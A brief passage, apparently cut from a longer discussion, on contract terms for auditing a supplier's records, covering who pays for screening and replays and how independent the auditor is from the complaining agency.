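The agency could pay for the screen and the first replays, and the contract could require the supplier to reimburse it if a segment fails and the supplier can't explain why. An honest supplier would then pay only for keeping the record. The auditor would depend on the agency instead of the supplier, which is better, but it still wouldn't be fully independent because the agency is making the complaint.
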